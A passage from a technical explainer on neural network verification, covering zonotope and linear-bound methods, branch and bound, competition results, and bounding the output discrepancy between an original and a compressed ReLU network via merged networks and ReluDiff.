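for every $x$ in the region. It follows that $f$ is positive whenever $x$ exceeds 0.4. (The true threshold is 1/6.) From the box one can conclude only that the output is somewhere between −1.4 and 2.1, whatever the input. Teuber and colleagues build this property into their statement of the ReLU step: if one fixes the noise symbols of the input, the remaining zonotope still encloses the output for that particular input. When $f$ and $g$ share the symbol $\epsilon_1$, this is what allows a subtraction to cancel most of it.

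The same property helps compare two outputs of one network, such as the scores of two ACAS Xu advisories. The PyRAT paper gives an example in which the outputs are $3\epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1 - 2$ and $\epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1$. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], don't show which output is larger. Their difference is $2\epsilon_0 - 2$, which is never positive, so the first output never exceeds the second.

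The shapes can be combined. PyRAT always computes a box alongside its other shapes and intersects the results, because the box takes little computation and its ReLU rule adds no error of its own. For $f$, combining them gives the range [−1.4, 2.1] and the sloping bounds on $f(x)$.

Zonotopes take more computation than boxes. Every unstable neuron adds a symbol, so an ACAS Xu analysis starts with five symbols and can end with 305, and it must transform all the existing symbols at each later layer. PyRAT can merge symbols to keep their number below a limit, which is sound but loosens the bounds.

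### Constrained zonotopes

The constrained zonotopes in PyRAT are another way to remove the impossible outputs below zero. They keep the ReLU step above and add two inequalities for each unstable neuron, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$. Together with the upper line of the strip, these inequalities leave a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a single ReLU between $l$ and $u$.

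However, one can no longer calculate a neuron's limits directly from its weights. Finding the lower and upper limits takes two linear programs per neuron, and in a deep network the method needs these limits before it can apply the next ReLU. NNV and another tool, nnenum, also use linear programs to tighten the ReLU step when they run star sets approximately.

For $f$, the two linear programs return −1.4 and 2.1, the exact range. They are exact because $f$ takes its extreme values at the two ends of the region, where both neurons are at the left or right corners of their triangles and the triangles have no height. The enclosure isn't exact in the middle of the region. At $x = 0$, it allows outputs from −0.7 to 0.55, while the true output is −0.5.

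Linear programming solvers become slow as constraints accumulate, and their rounding errors can make a reported minimum slightly too high, which would make the bound unsound. PyRAT avoids both problems with Lagrange multipliers. To bound $f$ from below under the constraint $y_1 \ge 0$, it uses a multiplier $m \ge 0$ and minimizes $f - m y_1$ over all values of the noise symbols, ignoring the constraint. Wherever the constraint holds, $f - m y_1$ is at most $f$, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on $f$. Computing this minimum requires only a sum of absolute values.

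Setting $m = 0$ gives the ordinary zonotope bound of −2.45, and $m = 0.5$ improves it to about −1.93. With $m = 1$, $f - y_1$ equals $-y_2$, whose minimum of −1.4 is the exact answer. With $m = 2$, the bound worsens to −2.1. All four values are valid lower bounds, so a program can search for good multipliers with the gradient methods used to train neural networks and stop whenever it runs out of time.

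### Linear bounds in terms of the input

Symbolic methods drop the extra noise symbols. For each neuron, they store two affine functions of the network's input, which give a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value. In the data structure described in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), each function has one coefficient per input and a constant, so a neuron in a five-input ACAS Xu network needs twelve numbers at any depth.

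Wang and colleagues' ReluVal was an early system of this kind. An affine layer combines the lower and upper functions the way it combines the limits of a box, swapping them for negative weights. A stable neuron passes its functions on unchanged if it is always active and sets them to zero if it is always inactive. For an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0. It keeps the upper function only if it is positive on the whole region, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value.

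On the toy steering network, where no neuron is unstable, this gives the true range of [6, 16]. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, symbolic intervals cut the overestimation of plain intervals by about 86%. On $f$, however, they do no better than plain intervals. Both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal's symbolic step replaces both pairs of functions with constants and returns the box [−1.4, 2.1], which does not depend on $x$.

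DeepPoly and the CROWN family of methods also bound unstable neurons with sloping lines. The PyRAT paper describes the two approaches as mathematically equivalent. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, as in the zonotope. The lower line is $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1, so it doesn't have to be parallel to the upper line. To bound the output, the methods use whichever line keeps the bound valid for each neuron. An upper bound on $f$ uses the upper line of the first neuron, which has output weight 1, and the lower line of the second, which has output weight −1. In deeper networks, the methods start at the output and substitute lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input.

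Here is how the choice of $\alpha$ affects the bounds on $f$:

| α for the two neurons | Lower bound on f(x) | Upper bound on f(x) | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.7x − 0.7 | 1.05x + 1.05 | [−1.4, 2.1] |
| 0.5 and 0.778 | 1.75x − 0.7 | 1.75x + 0.66 | [−2.45, 2.41] |
| 1 and 1 | 2.8x − 0.7 | 1.95x + 0.55 | [−3.5, 2.5] |

The middle row sets $\alpha = \lambda$, which makes the lines parallel and reproduces the zonotope, so the zonotope's loose range for $f$ comes from this choice of slope. The best slope depends on the question. With $\alpha = 0$ the output range is exact, but the lower bound is never positive. With $\alpha = 1$ the range is the loosest of the three, but the lower bound proves that $f$ is positive for every $x$ above 0.25, whereas the zonotope proves this only for $x$ above 0.4.

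A common fixed rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, because this encloses the graph in the smaller triangle. For the second neuron of $f$, the rule gives $\alpha = 1$, and the upper bound is 2.5 instead of 2.1. The $\alpha$-CROWN method instead chooses the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. As with PyRAT's multipliers, any permitted value gives a true bound, so the search doesn't have to find the optimum.

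### Splitting the region or fixing a neuron's sign

When a bound is too loose to decide a question, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. If it splits the input region, some neurons that were unstable on the whole region keep one sign on a part of it, and their error disappears. For the others, the interval from $l$ to $u$ narrows, which makes the strip around the ReLU thinner because its height is at most a quarter of the interval's width.

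Cutting the region at $x = 0$ tightens the zonotope bounds for $f$. On the left half, both neurons are stable, so the result is exact, [−1.4, −0.5]. On the right half, only the second neuron is unstable, its input now lies in [−0.4, 0.5], and the zonotope gives [−0.5, 2.32]. Together the halves give [−1.4, 2.32], compared with [−2.45, 2.41] before the cut. Cutting the right half again at $x = 0.5$ lowers the upper bound to 2.14.

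Wang and colleagues prove that such cuts can make the error of interval analysis as small as desired, because dividing each input's interval into $N$ equal parts leaves an excess width at most proportional to $1/N$. Their printed formula combines only the $N$ boxes along the diagonal, but covering a region with $d$ inputs takes $N^d$ boxes. Halving every interval gives a manageable 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but $2^{784}$ boxes for a small image with 784 pixels.

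Verifiers therefore avoid cuts that don't help. ReluVal bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input and first bisects the input with the greatest estimated influence. If the slope with respect to an input never changes sign, ReluVal doesn't need to bisect that input, because the output's extremes occur at the ends of the input's interval. For $f$, the slope lies between 0 and 3, so $f(-1)$ and $f(1)$ give the exact range. With techniques like these, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu properties. It took less than four hours to prove one property that Reluplex hadn't settled in five days.

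Xiang and colleagues use sampled outputs to decide which input boxes to split. Their algorithm doesn't split a box if its computed outputs fall within the range of outputs already seen in simulations, because a finer analysis of that box couldn't reduce the overall range. On a model of a robotic arm with two joint angles as inputs, the algorithm needed 397 boxes, while a uniform grid needed 16,384 for the same output range. The running time fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.14.

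Even well-chosen cuts don't scale to many inputs. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that bisection becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. The alternative is to split on an unstable neuron, assuming one sign for its input in each subproblem, as the exact star method does. But here the verifier can stop splitting a subproblem once its bounds are good enough, so it may never have to consider most of the possible cases. This strategy, which mixed-integer solvers also use, is called branch and bound.

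Each subproblem must keep its sign assumption as a constraint on the input. If we assume that the first neuron of $f$ is active and replace its output with $2.1x$, but still let $x$ range over all of [−1, 1], the zonotope gives [−3.5, 2.41], which is worse than without the split. Restricting $x$ to [0, 1], as the assumption requires, and recomputing the limits of the second neuron gives [−0.5, 2.32], the same as cutting the region at zero. The two kinds of split are equivalent when there is only one input. With more inputs, the condition that a neuron's input is positive usually cuts the region at a slant, so the remaining part is no longer a box. A constrained zonotope can include this condition as another inequality. $\beta$-CROWN adds it to the linear bounds with a multiplier, much as PyRAT handles its constraints.

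### What the leading verifiers use

The top tools in the annual verification competition combine linear bounds with branch and bound, and run many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, named after the two methods above, won every edition from 2021 to 2026. Its developers describe an addition called Clip-and-Verify in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It removes the parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled and tightens the limits of the hidden neurons over the rest. They report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one family of control problems.

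In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, a newcomer, decided 3,108. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it uses nearly all the methods described so far: zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs, slope optimization and branch and bound. PyRAT, which uses several kinds of zonotope, came third. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, records contradictory combinations of signs so that it doesn't try them again, a technique taken from logic solvers. CORA, in sixth, propagates zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons.

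Another entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. This deliberately minimal tool searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and $\alpha$-CROWN bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting may not account for the whole gap, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and may have run out of time on problems that its bounds could have settled.

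Faster computation can also make the bounds less rigorous. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT can round every operation in the pessimistic direction, so its bounds hold for exact real arithmetic. It can't control the rounding on a graphics processor, so its bounds no longer have this guarantee. Programming errors are a separate risk. The organizers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, and listed none for Vibecheck or PyRAT.

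Even the winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, leaves some problems unsolved. The 2026 benchmarks include image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. While preparing these benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on about 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the worst network.

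## Merging the two networks into one that outputs their difference

Subtracting one network's output set from the other's can overstate how much the networks differ, even when both sets are exact, because it pairs outputs from different inputs. For the example pair, subtraction gives [−3.4, 3.6] instead of a discrepancy of 0.1, because it pairs outputs such as $f(1)$ and $g(-1)$.

A bound of this kind mostly measures how much the outputs vary across $X$. Comparing $f$ with itself in this way would give 3.5 instead of zero. Cutting $X$ into pieces lowers the bound, but the example pair needs 400 equal pieces to get down to 0.11.

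A merged network avoids the problem by passing the same input through both networks and subtracting their outputs. Its output set contains exactly the differences the two networks can produce on a shared input.

### Building the merged network

Xiang and Shao construct the merged network from the weights of $f$ and $g$ without any training. The two networks must have the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs, but their hidden layers can differ in number and width. Let $f$ have $L$ layers and $g$ have $S$ layers, counting the output layers, with $S \le L$. (If $g$ is the deeper one, we can swap the two, since the norm of the difference stays the same.)

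The first layer stacks the two first layers on top of each other, so that both read the same $x$:

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} W_f^{(1)} \\ W_g^{(1)} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} b_f^{(1)} \\ b_g^{(1)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

From the second layer on, each network must read only its own values. The weight matrices are therefore block-diagonal, with zeros wherever a neuron of one network would read from the other:

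$$W^{(i)} = \begin{bmatrix} W_f^{(i)} & 0 \\ 0 & W_g^{(i)} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b^{(i)} = \begin{bmatrix} b_f^{(i)} \\ b_g^{(i)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $g$ has fewer hidden layers than $f$, the merged network carries the values from $g$'s last hidden layer unchanged through the remaining hidden layers of $f$. In those layers, the lower block is the identity matrix with zero biases and no ReLU. Layer $L$ then applies both output layers side by side. One more layer, with weights $[\,I \;\; {-I}\,]$ and no ReLU, subtracts the outputs of $g$ from those of $f$.

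A ReLU in the padding layers wouldn't change the function, because its inputs are already outputs of a ReLU and can't be negative. But it could affect an approximate analysis. In the example, the zonotope for the first neuron of $g$ extends down to −1, so the analysis would treat a second ReLU as unstable and add another noise term, which padding without a ReLU avoids.

The example pair has one hidden layer on each side and needs no padding. Its merged network is

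$$W^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.1 \\ -0.9 \\ 2 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \\ 0 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W^{(3)} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with zero biases in the last two layers. At $x = 0.7$, the ReLU inputs are 1.47, −0.13, 1.4 and −0.2. The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero, the second layer returns the outputs 1.47 and 1.4, and the third returns their difference, 0.07. There is no ReLU between the last two layers, so we can multiply them into a single row of weights, (1, −1, −1, 1).

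### Why the largest norm is the discrepancy

The proof follows the two halves through the layers. After the first layer, the merged vector consists of the first hidden layer of $f$ at $x$ above the first hidden layer of $g$ at the same $x$. Suppose that after some layer the upper half holds the values of $f$ and the lower half those of $g$. The zeros in the next weight matrix keep the halves apart, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately, so each half advances by one layer of its own network or, in the padding, stays as it is. After layer $L$ the vector is therefore $(f(x), g(x))$. The last layer returns

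$$h(x) = \begin{bmatrix} I & -I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} f(x) \\ g(x) \end{bmatrix} = f(x) - g(x).$$

This holds for every $x$ in $X$, so the output reachable set of $h$ is exactly $\{f(x) - g(x) : x \in X\}$. The discrepancy is the largest norm of any point in that set:

$$d = \max_{x \in X} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert = \max_{y \in h(X)} \lVert y \rVert .$$

If a method returns an over-approximation of $h(X)$, the largest norm in it is at least $d$, so it is a sound bound.

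Finding the largest norm is usually the easy part. A norm is convex, so on a polytope it is largest at a corner, and Xiang and Shao suggest testing all the corners. For the infinity norm, the largest and smallest values of each output are enough. Finding them takes two linear programs per output for a star, but only a sum of absolute values for a zonotope.

Since $h$ is an ordinary ReLU network, the tools of the previous two sections apply to it unchanged. A single-network verifier can therefore test whether $f$ is epsilon-equivalent to $g$ by checking that every output of $h$ stays between −epsilon and epsilon. Teuber and colleagues note that deciding epsilon-equivalence is coNP-complete, so a single input can refute equivalence, but no known method proves it quickly for every pair.

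### The example pair, exactly and approximately

The exact star method starts with the interval [−1, 1] and one coefficient $\alpha$, which equals $x$. The first layer maps it to a segment in four dimensions. Splitting on the first neuron of $f$ cuts the segment at $\alpha = 0$, and splitting on the second cuts it at 5/9. The first neuron of $g$ needs no split, because $2\alpha$ has the same sign as $2.1\alpha$ and the earlier cut has already settled it. The second neuron of $g$ adds a cut at 0.5, which leaves four stars:

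| Constraint on α | Values after the ReLU (f, f, g, g) | Output of h | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | 0, 0.5 − 0.9α, 0, 0.5 − α | −0.1α | [0, 0.1] |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 | 2.1α, 0.5 − 0.9α, 2α, 0.5 − α | 0 | [0, 0] |
| 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 5/9 | 2.1α, 0.5 − 0.9α, 2α, 0 | α − 0.5 | [0, 0.056] |
| 5/9 ≤ α ≤ 1 | 2.1α, 0, 2α, 0 | 0.1α | [0.056, 0.1] |

The union is [0, 0.1], so the method returns the true discrepancy of 0.1. The four neurons have 16 on-off patterns, but 12 of them are either impossible or occur only at $x = 0$, leaving four. Each network has three pieces, so pairing every piece of one with every piece of the other would give nine. A compressed network that switches its neurons at nearly the same inputs as the original adds few pieces, so merging can take much less computation than doubling the number of neurons would suggest.

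Merging alone doesn't guarantee a better bound. If we propagate boxes through $h$, the four neurons have the ranges [0, 2.1], [0, 1.4], [0, 2] and [0, 1.5], and combining them with the weights (1, −1, −1, 1) gives [−3.4, 3.6] again. Although the two networks now share an input, a box doesn't record how each neuron depends on that input.

A zonotope does record this. Using the symbol $\epsilon_1$ for the input in both networks, and the ReLU step from the previous section, the outputs are

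$$f: \; -0.019 + 1.75\epsilon_1 + 0.525\epsilon_2 - 0.156\epsilon_3, \qquad g: \; -0.063 + 1.75\epsilon_1 + 0.5\epsilon_4 - 0.188\epsilon_5 .$$

Subtracting them removes $\epsilon_1$ altogether:

$$f - g: \; 0.043 + 0.525\epsilon_2 - 0.156\epsilon_3 - 0.5\epsilon_4 + 0.188\epsilon_5 .$$

The absolute values of the four weights add up to 1.368, so the range is [−1.325, 1.411]. With a separate input symbol for each network, the two terms of 1.75 would add up instead of cancelling, and the bound would be 4.91. The terms cancel completely here because $f$ and $g$ both rise by exactly 3.5 between the ends of the region. For most pairs of networks, a small multiple of the input symbol would remain.

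The bound of 1.411 is still 14 times the true value, and all of it comes from the ReLU steps. Each unstable neuron has its own noise symbol, and the analysis lets these symbols vary independently, but they actually depend on $x$, often in nearly the same way for $f$ and $g$. For the first neuron of each network, the symbol must equal $2|x| - 1$ to reproduce the true ReLU output. So $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_4$ are always equal, and $0.525\epsilon_2 - 0.5\epsilon_4$ is never larger than 0.025, but the zonotope allows it to reach 1.025. If the two neurons shared a symbol, the bound would drop to 0.411.

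Enclosing each neuron more tightly doesn't solve this. The constrained zonotope replaces each strip with the smallest possible triangle, yet its range for $f - g$ is [−1.2, 1.3]. Linear bounds with the best choice of slopes also give an upper bound of 1.3. The worst case occurs at $x = 0$, where the true difference is zero. At that point, the triangles allow the first neuron of $f$ to output 1.05 while the first neuron of $g$ outputs 0, although both receive an input of zero.

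Splitting the region works much better. To the left of $x = 0$, all four neurons are stable, and the zonotope gives the exact range [0, 0.1]. To the right, only the second neuron in each network is unstable, and the range is [−0.25, 0.322]. Another cut at 0.5 leaves only one unstable neuron, on one of the pieces, and lowers the bound to 0.144. Adding a cut at 5/9 would make the result exact.

| Method | Range for f(x) − g(x) | Bound on the discrepancy |
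|---|---|---|
| Separate zonotopes | [−4.825, 4.911] | 4.911 |
| Separate exact ranges | [−3.4, 3.6] | 3.6 |
| Merged, boxes | [−3.4, 3.6] | 3.6 |
| Merged, zonotope | [−1.325, 1.411] | 1.411 |
| Merged, constrained zonotope | [−1.2, 1.3] | 1.3 |
| Merged, zonotope, cut at 0 | [−0.25, 0.322] | 0.322 |
| Merged, zonotope, cut at 0 and 0.5 | [0, 0.144] | 0.144 |
| Merged, exact stars | [0, 0.1] | 0.1 |

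The looseness of the uncut zonotope depends little on how much the networks differ. Merging $f$ with an identical copy of itself would still give a bound of 1.36. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows errors accumulating in the same way for a pair of identical networks.

### Approximate bisimulation

Xiang and Shao call two networks "approximately bisimilar with precision epsilon" when their outputs differ by at most epsilon. The term comes from the theory of transition systems, which consist of states, labelled steps between them, and an observation for each state. Two systems are bisimilar if every step in either one has a counterpart in the other with the same label, leading to a state with the same observation, and if this continues to hold after each pair of steps.

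Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, loosened this definition to require only that observations stay within a chosen distance of each other. They argued that exact relationships limit how much a system can be compressed, and they wanted to use small systems to check the safety of large ones. The large system is safe if every observation the small system can produce is further from the unsafe observations than the distance between the two systems.

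A feedforward network has no sequence of steps, and each input produces exactly one output. If we treat the input as the label, $f(x)$ can only be matched with $g(x)$, and the definition reduces to $\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert \le \epsilon$ for all $x$ in $X$, which is epsilon-equivalence. Girard and Pappas prove that for deterministic systems the bisimulation distance equals a simpler distance that compares trajectories with the same labels. The bisimulation terminology connects network compression to control theory, but it doesn't make the guarantee stronger.

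Readers who go back to Xiang and Shao's paper should know that two of its printed definitions are wrong. Equation 9 defines the distance between the networks as

$$\sup_{y_1 \in Y_1,\; y_2 \in Y_2} \lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert ,$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two output sets. (The supremum, sup, is the largest value or the limit that the values approach.) This chooses the two outputs independently, so it gives 3.6 for the example pair and repeats the mistake that the merged network is supposed to avoid. Equation 11 takes the supremum of $\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert$ over a single input $x$, which gives 0.1. The surrounding text speaks of outputs generated from the same input, and the merged network computes the quantity in equation 11, so that is clearly the intended one.

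The other mistake is in Definition 5, which sets the approximate bisimulation error to the supremum of all epsilon for which the networks are approximately bisimilar. Two networks that differ by at most 0.1 also differ by at most any larger number, so this supremum is always infinite. The definition should take the least epsilon. Girard and Pappas describe their distance as the tightest precision, and Pola and Di Benedetto (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, restate the one-directional version of it with an infimum (greatest lower bound).

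Both slips reappear in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024). A companion paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (Xiang and Shao, 2022), avoids them by dropping the bisimulation wording and defining the distance directly over identical inputs. However, its first proposition is wrong, because it enlarges the small network's output set by only half the discrepancy, and covering the large network's outputs requires the full discrepancy. In the example, enlarging [−1.5, 2] by half the discrepancy gives [−1.55, 2.05], which doesn't contain $f(1) = 2.1$.

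None of these errors affects the construction of the merged network or the proof that its output is $f(x) - g(x)$.

Work on compression also uses the word "bisimulation" in an unrelated sense. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) defines a bisimulation between the neurons of a single network, and builds a smaller network by combining neurons that behave alike. The approximate version only requires related neurons to agree within a bound, which allows larger reductions but changes the network's output.

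### What a discrepancy of 26 means

Xiang and Shao first tested the method on a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output. They trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, on the random network's inputs and outputs. The merged network has 60 ReLU neurons in each of its first two hidden layers. Each of the next three has 50, plus padding that carries the small network's ten values forward. They computed the reachable set with NNV and obtained an epsilon of 26.1227.

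They then plotted sampled outputs of the large network against a band extending 26.1227 above and below the small network's output. Every sample fell inside the band, as it would with any sound bound.

The difference of 26 is hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the input region nor the scale of the outputs. It would be negligible if the large network's outputs ranged over tens of thousands, but it would make the small network useless as a replacement if they ranged over 20. Random weights make the scale particularly hard to guess, since outputs can grow or shrink by a large factor with each layer. The figure may also be an overestimate. The paper doesn't specify whether NNV ran in exact or approximate mode for this test, and it describes the epsilons in its later ACAS Xu verification test as over-approximations.

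Two more numbers would make such a result informative. The first is the relative error, epsilon divided by the width of the output range, which is 0.1 / 3.5, or about 3%, for the example pair. The second is the gap between epsilon and the largest sampled difference, which is the most by which epsilon can exceed the true maximum difference.

Chen and colleagues report a similar test and also plot the output ranges. Their random network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and two outputs, and their small network has two hidden layers of five neurons. Each input ranges from 0 to 0.5. The discrepancy bound is 0.107, and the plots show one output spread over roughly 2 units and the other over roughly 1.5. The small network's outputs are therefore guaranteed to differ from the random network's by at most about 5% of the first range and 7% of the second. Retraining the small network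 on the worst inputs lowered the bound to 0.069.

### Doubled inputs and convolutional networks

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, build the merged network slightly differently. They treat the affine map and the ReLU as separate layers, and they require both networks to perform the same kind of operation at each layer, after padding the shallower one with identity layers. Every affine layer is block-diagonal, including the first. The merged network therefore reads a doubled input $(x, x)$, and the first weight matrix for the example pair becomes

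$$\begin{bmatrix} 2.1 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This makes the layers more uniform, but the input set must now contain only points whose two halves are equal. For the example pair, the right set is the diagonal of the square $[-1, 1]^2$, which is a star with centre (0, 0), the single basis vector (1, 1) and $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. If someone entered the whole square instead, the two networks would receive independent inputs. An exact analysis would return [−3.4, 3.6], and a zonotope analysis would return the bound of 4.91. Xiang and Shao's stacked first layer prevents this mistake because it accepts only one input.

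Mo and colleagues also compute a separate discrepancy for each output, which is more useful than a single norm when the outputs are scores for different classes. They describe this discrepancy as the largest magnitude of the difference, but their formula takes the maximum without an absolute value. For $g - f$ in the example, which lies between −0.1 and 0, the formula would give zero. Recording both the smallest and the largest difference for each output avoids this problem.

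They tried the method on a classifier for handwritten digits with hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons, and on a compressed version a quarter of its file size. On ten test images, the largest differences, averaged over the ten digit scores, ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. They used these values to retrain the compressed network. As with the random network, they don't state how large a region around each image the figures cover.

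Merging also works for convolutional networks. Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, represent the possible input images with ImageStars, which are stars whose centre and basis vectors are images. To merge two ImageStars, they stack the centres and the basis images but keep one common list of coefficients. Both networks then receive the same image for each choice of coefficients, just as they share $\alpha$ in the example.

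A merged convolutional layer applies each network's filters to that network's half. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window of the image, so it is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. If more than one pixel in a window could be the largest, the method creates a new set for each such pixel, with linear constraints that require that pixel to be the largest. Layers of 1 × 1 filters that copy their input can pad the shallower network.

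Mo and Xiang applied this to a version of the VGG16 image classifier with 7.9 million parameters and a compressed copy whose weights took up 8 megabytes instead of 30. Because such a test is only feasible on a tiny input region, they took one picture of an airplane and let pixels in its top left corner change by up to 0.05. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy, 80% and 81%, but the original gave "airplane" a score of 16.0, while the copy's score was guaranteed to be between 43.1 and 46.6.

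They concluded that this compression method is unsuitable for safety-critical applications, but much of the discrepancy may be a harmless change of scale. In their results, for the three classes with the largest scores in absolute value, the copy's scores are all roughly two and a half to three times the original's. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change which class wins, though it would matter if another part of the system used the size of the scores.

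The airplane computation took about 20 minutes. For images that the two networks classified differently, where a comparison matters most, the computation took between one and ten hours or ran out of memory.

*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023), by the same group, merges networks with their low-precision versions. As an alternative to reachable sets, the group's *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) bounds worst-case errors with Lipschitz constants, which limit how steeply a function can change.

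## Bounding the difference at every layer

A verifier that compares networks should at least be able to prove that a network equals itself. Paulsen and colleagues tested this on ReluVal and DeepPoly, two verifiers designed for single networks. They merged a network with an identical copy and used each tool to try to prove that the output stays close to zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly can't prove it however long it runs, because it isn't complete.

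The merged zonotope failed the same test on the example network $f$, with a bound of 1.36 instead of zero, because it subtracted only at the output, after the errors had built up.

Paulsen and colleagues wrote ReluDiff, a tool that subtracts much earlier. It pairs each neuron of $f$ with the matching neuron of $g$ and bounds their difference at every layer, an approach they call differential verification. If the networks are identical, these differences are all zero, and ReluDiff finishes the proof in less than a second.

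### How a difference passes through the weights

Consider a single connection between two neurons. Suppose the neuron at its start outputs $a_f$ in the original network and $a_g$ in the compressed one, and the connection has weights $w_f$ and $w_g$. Adding and subtracting $w_f a_g$ gives

$$w_f a_f - w_g a_g = w_f\,(a_f - a_g) + (w_f - w_g)\,a_g .$$

The first term on the right is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by the weight in $f$. The second is the new difference that the weight change creates. Summing over all incoming connections and adding the difference in biases gives the difference between the two neurons' ReLU inputs. This step is exact. (Paulsen and colleagues use the mirror image, which scales the old difference by $w_g$ and multiplies the weight change by $a_f$.)

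Both networks receive the same $x$, so the difference starts at zero. In the example pair, the first neurons receive $2.1x$ and $2x$, and the second neurons receive $0.5 - 0.9x$ and $0.5 - x$. In both cases the difference is $0.1x$, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], although a single ReLU input can vary by as much as 4.2.

The method still has to bound the activations of at least one network, because they appear in the second term. But it multiplies them by the weight change, so an error in these bounds has little effect on the final bound. Suppose rounding had also changed the first output weight from 1 to 0.9. The new term would be 0.1 times the first neuron of $g$, which is at most 0.2. If the analysis overestimated that neuron's maximum by 0.5, the final bound would rise by 0.05.

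### Nine cases for a pair of ReLUs

Each neuron of a pair can be always off, always on or unstable on the region, so there are nine combinations. Let $p$ be the ReLU input in $f$, $q$ the ReLU input in $g$, and $d = p - q$. Let $u_p$ and $u_q$ be the largest values of $p$ and $q$. The difference after the ReLU, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, is then as follows:

| | g always off | g always on | g unstable |
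|---|---|---|---|
| **f always off** | 0 | −q | between −u_q and 0 |
| **f always on** | p | d | min(p, d) |
| **f unstable** | between 0 and u_p | max(−q, d) | between 0 and d |

In the four cases without an unstable neuron, ReluDiff keeps the formula in terms of $x$. In the other five, it replaces the formula with a numerical limit on at least one side.

When both neurons are unstable, $r$ lies between 0 and $d$ because the slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1. Two inputs that differ by $d$ therefore give outputs that differ in the same direction and by no more than $d$. Also, $r$ can't exceed the largest output of the neuron in $f$ or fall below minus the largest output of the neuron in $g$. If $d$ ranges over $[l, u]$, these facts together give

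$$\max\left(\min(l, 0),\; -u_q\right) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min\left(\max(u, 0),\; u_p\right).$$

In the example networks, both pairs of neurons are unstable, and the rule gives [−0.1, 0.1] for each pair's difference. The output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first in both networks, so $f - g$ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The bound is 0.2, twice the true discrepancy, whereas the merged network's zonotope gave 1.411.

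This calculation uses a tighter rule that Paulsen and colleagues mention in a footnote. They proved it after submitting the paper and included the proof in their appendix. If $d$ can have either sign, the published algorithm uses $-u_q$ as the lower limit even when $l$ is much closer to zero. It would give [−2, 0.1] and [−1.5, 0.1] for the two pairs, and 2.1 for the discrepancy. The footnote's version is the better one to use when reimplementing ReluDiff.

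Paulsen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. They round its weights to whole numbers and let the inputs range over [4, 6] and [1, 5]. They subtract the original from the compressed network, so their ranges are for $g - f$. The first hidden neuron receives $1.9x_1 - 2.1x_2$ in $f$ and $2x_1 - 2x_2$ in $g$. Both versions are unstable, and subtracting their separate output ranges would give [−9.3, 10]. But the difference between their inputs is $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which lies in [0.5, 1.1], so the difference between their outputs lies in [0, 1.1]. The final results are:

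| Analysis | Range for g(x) − f(x) |
|---|---|
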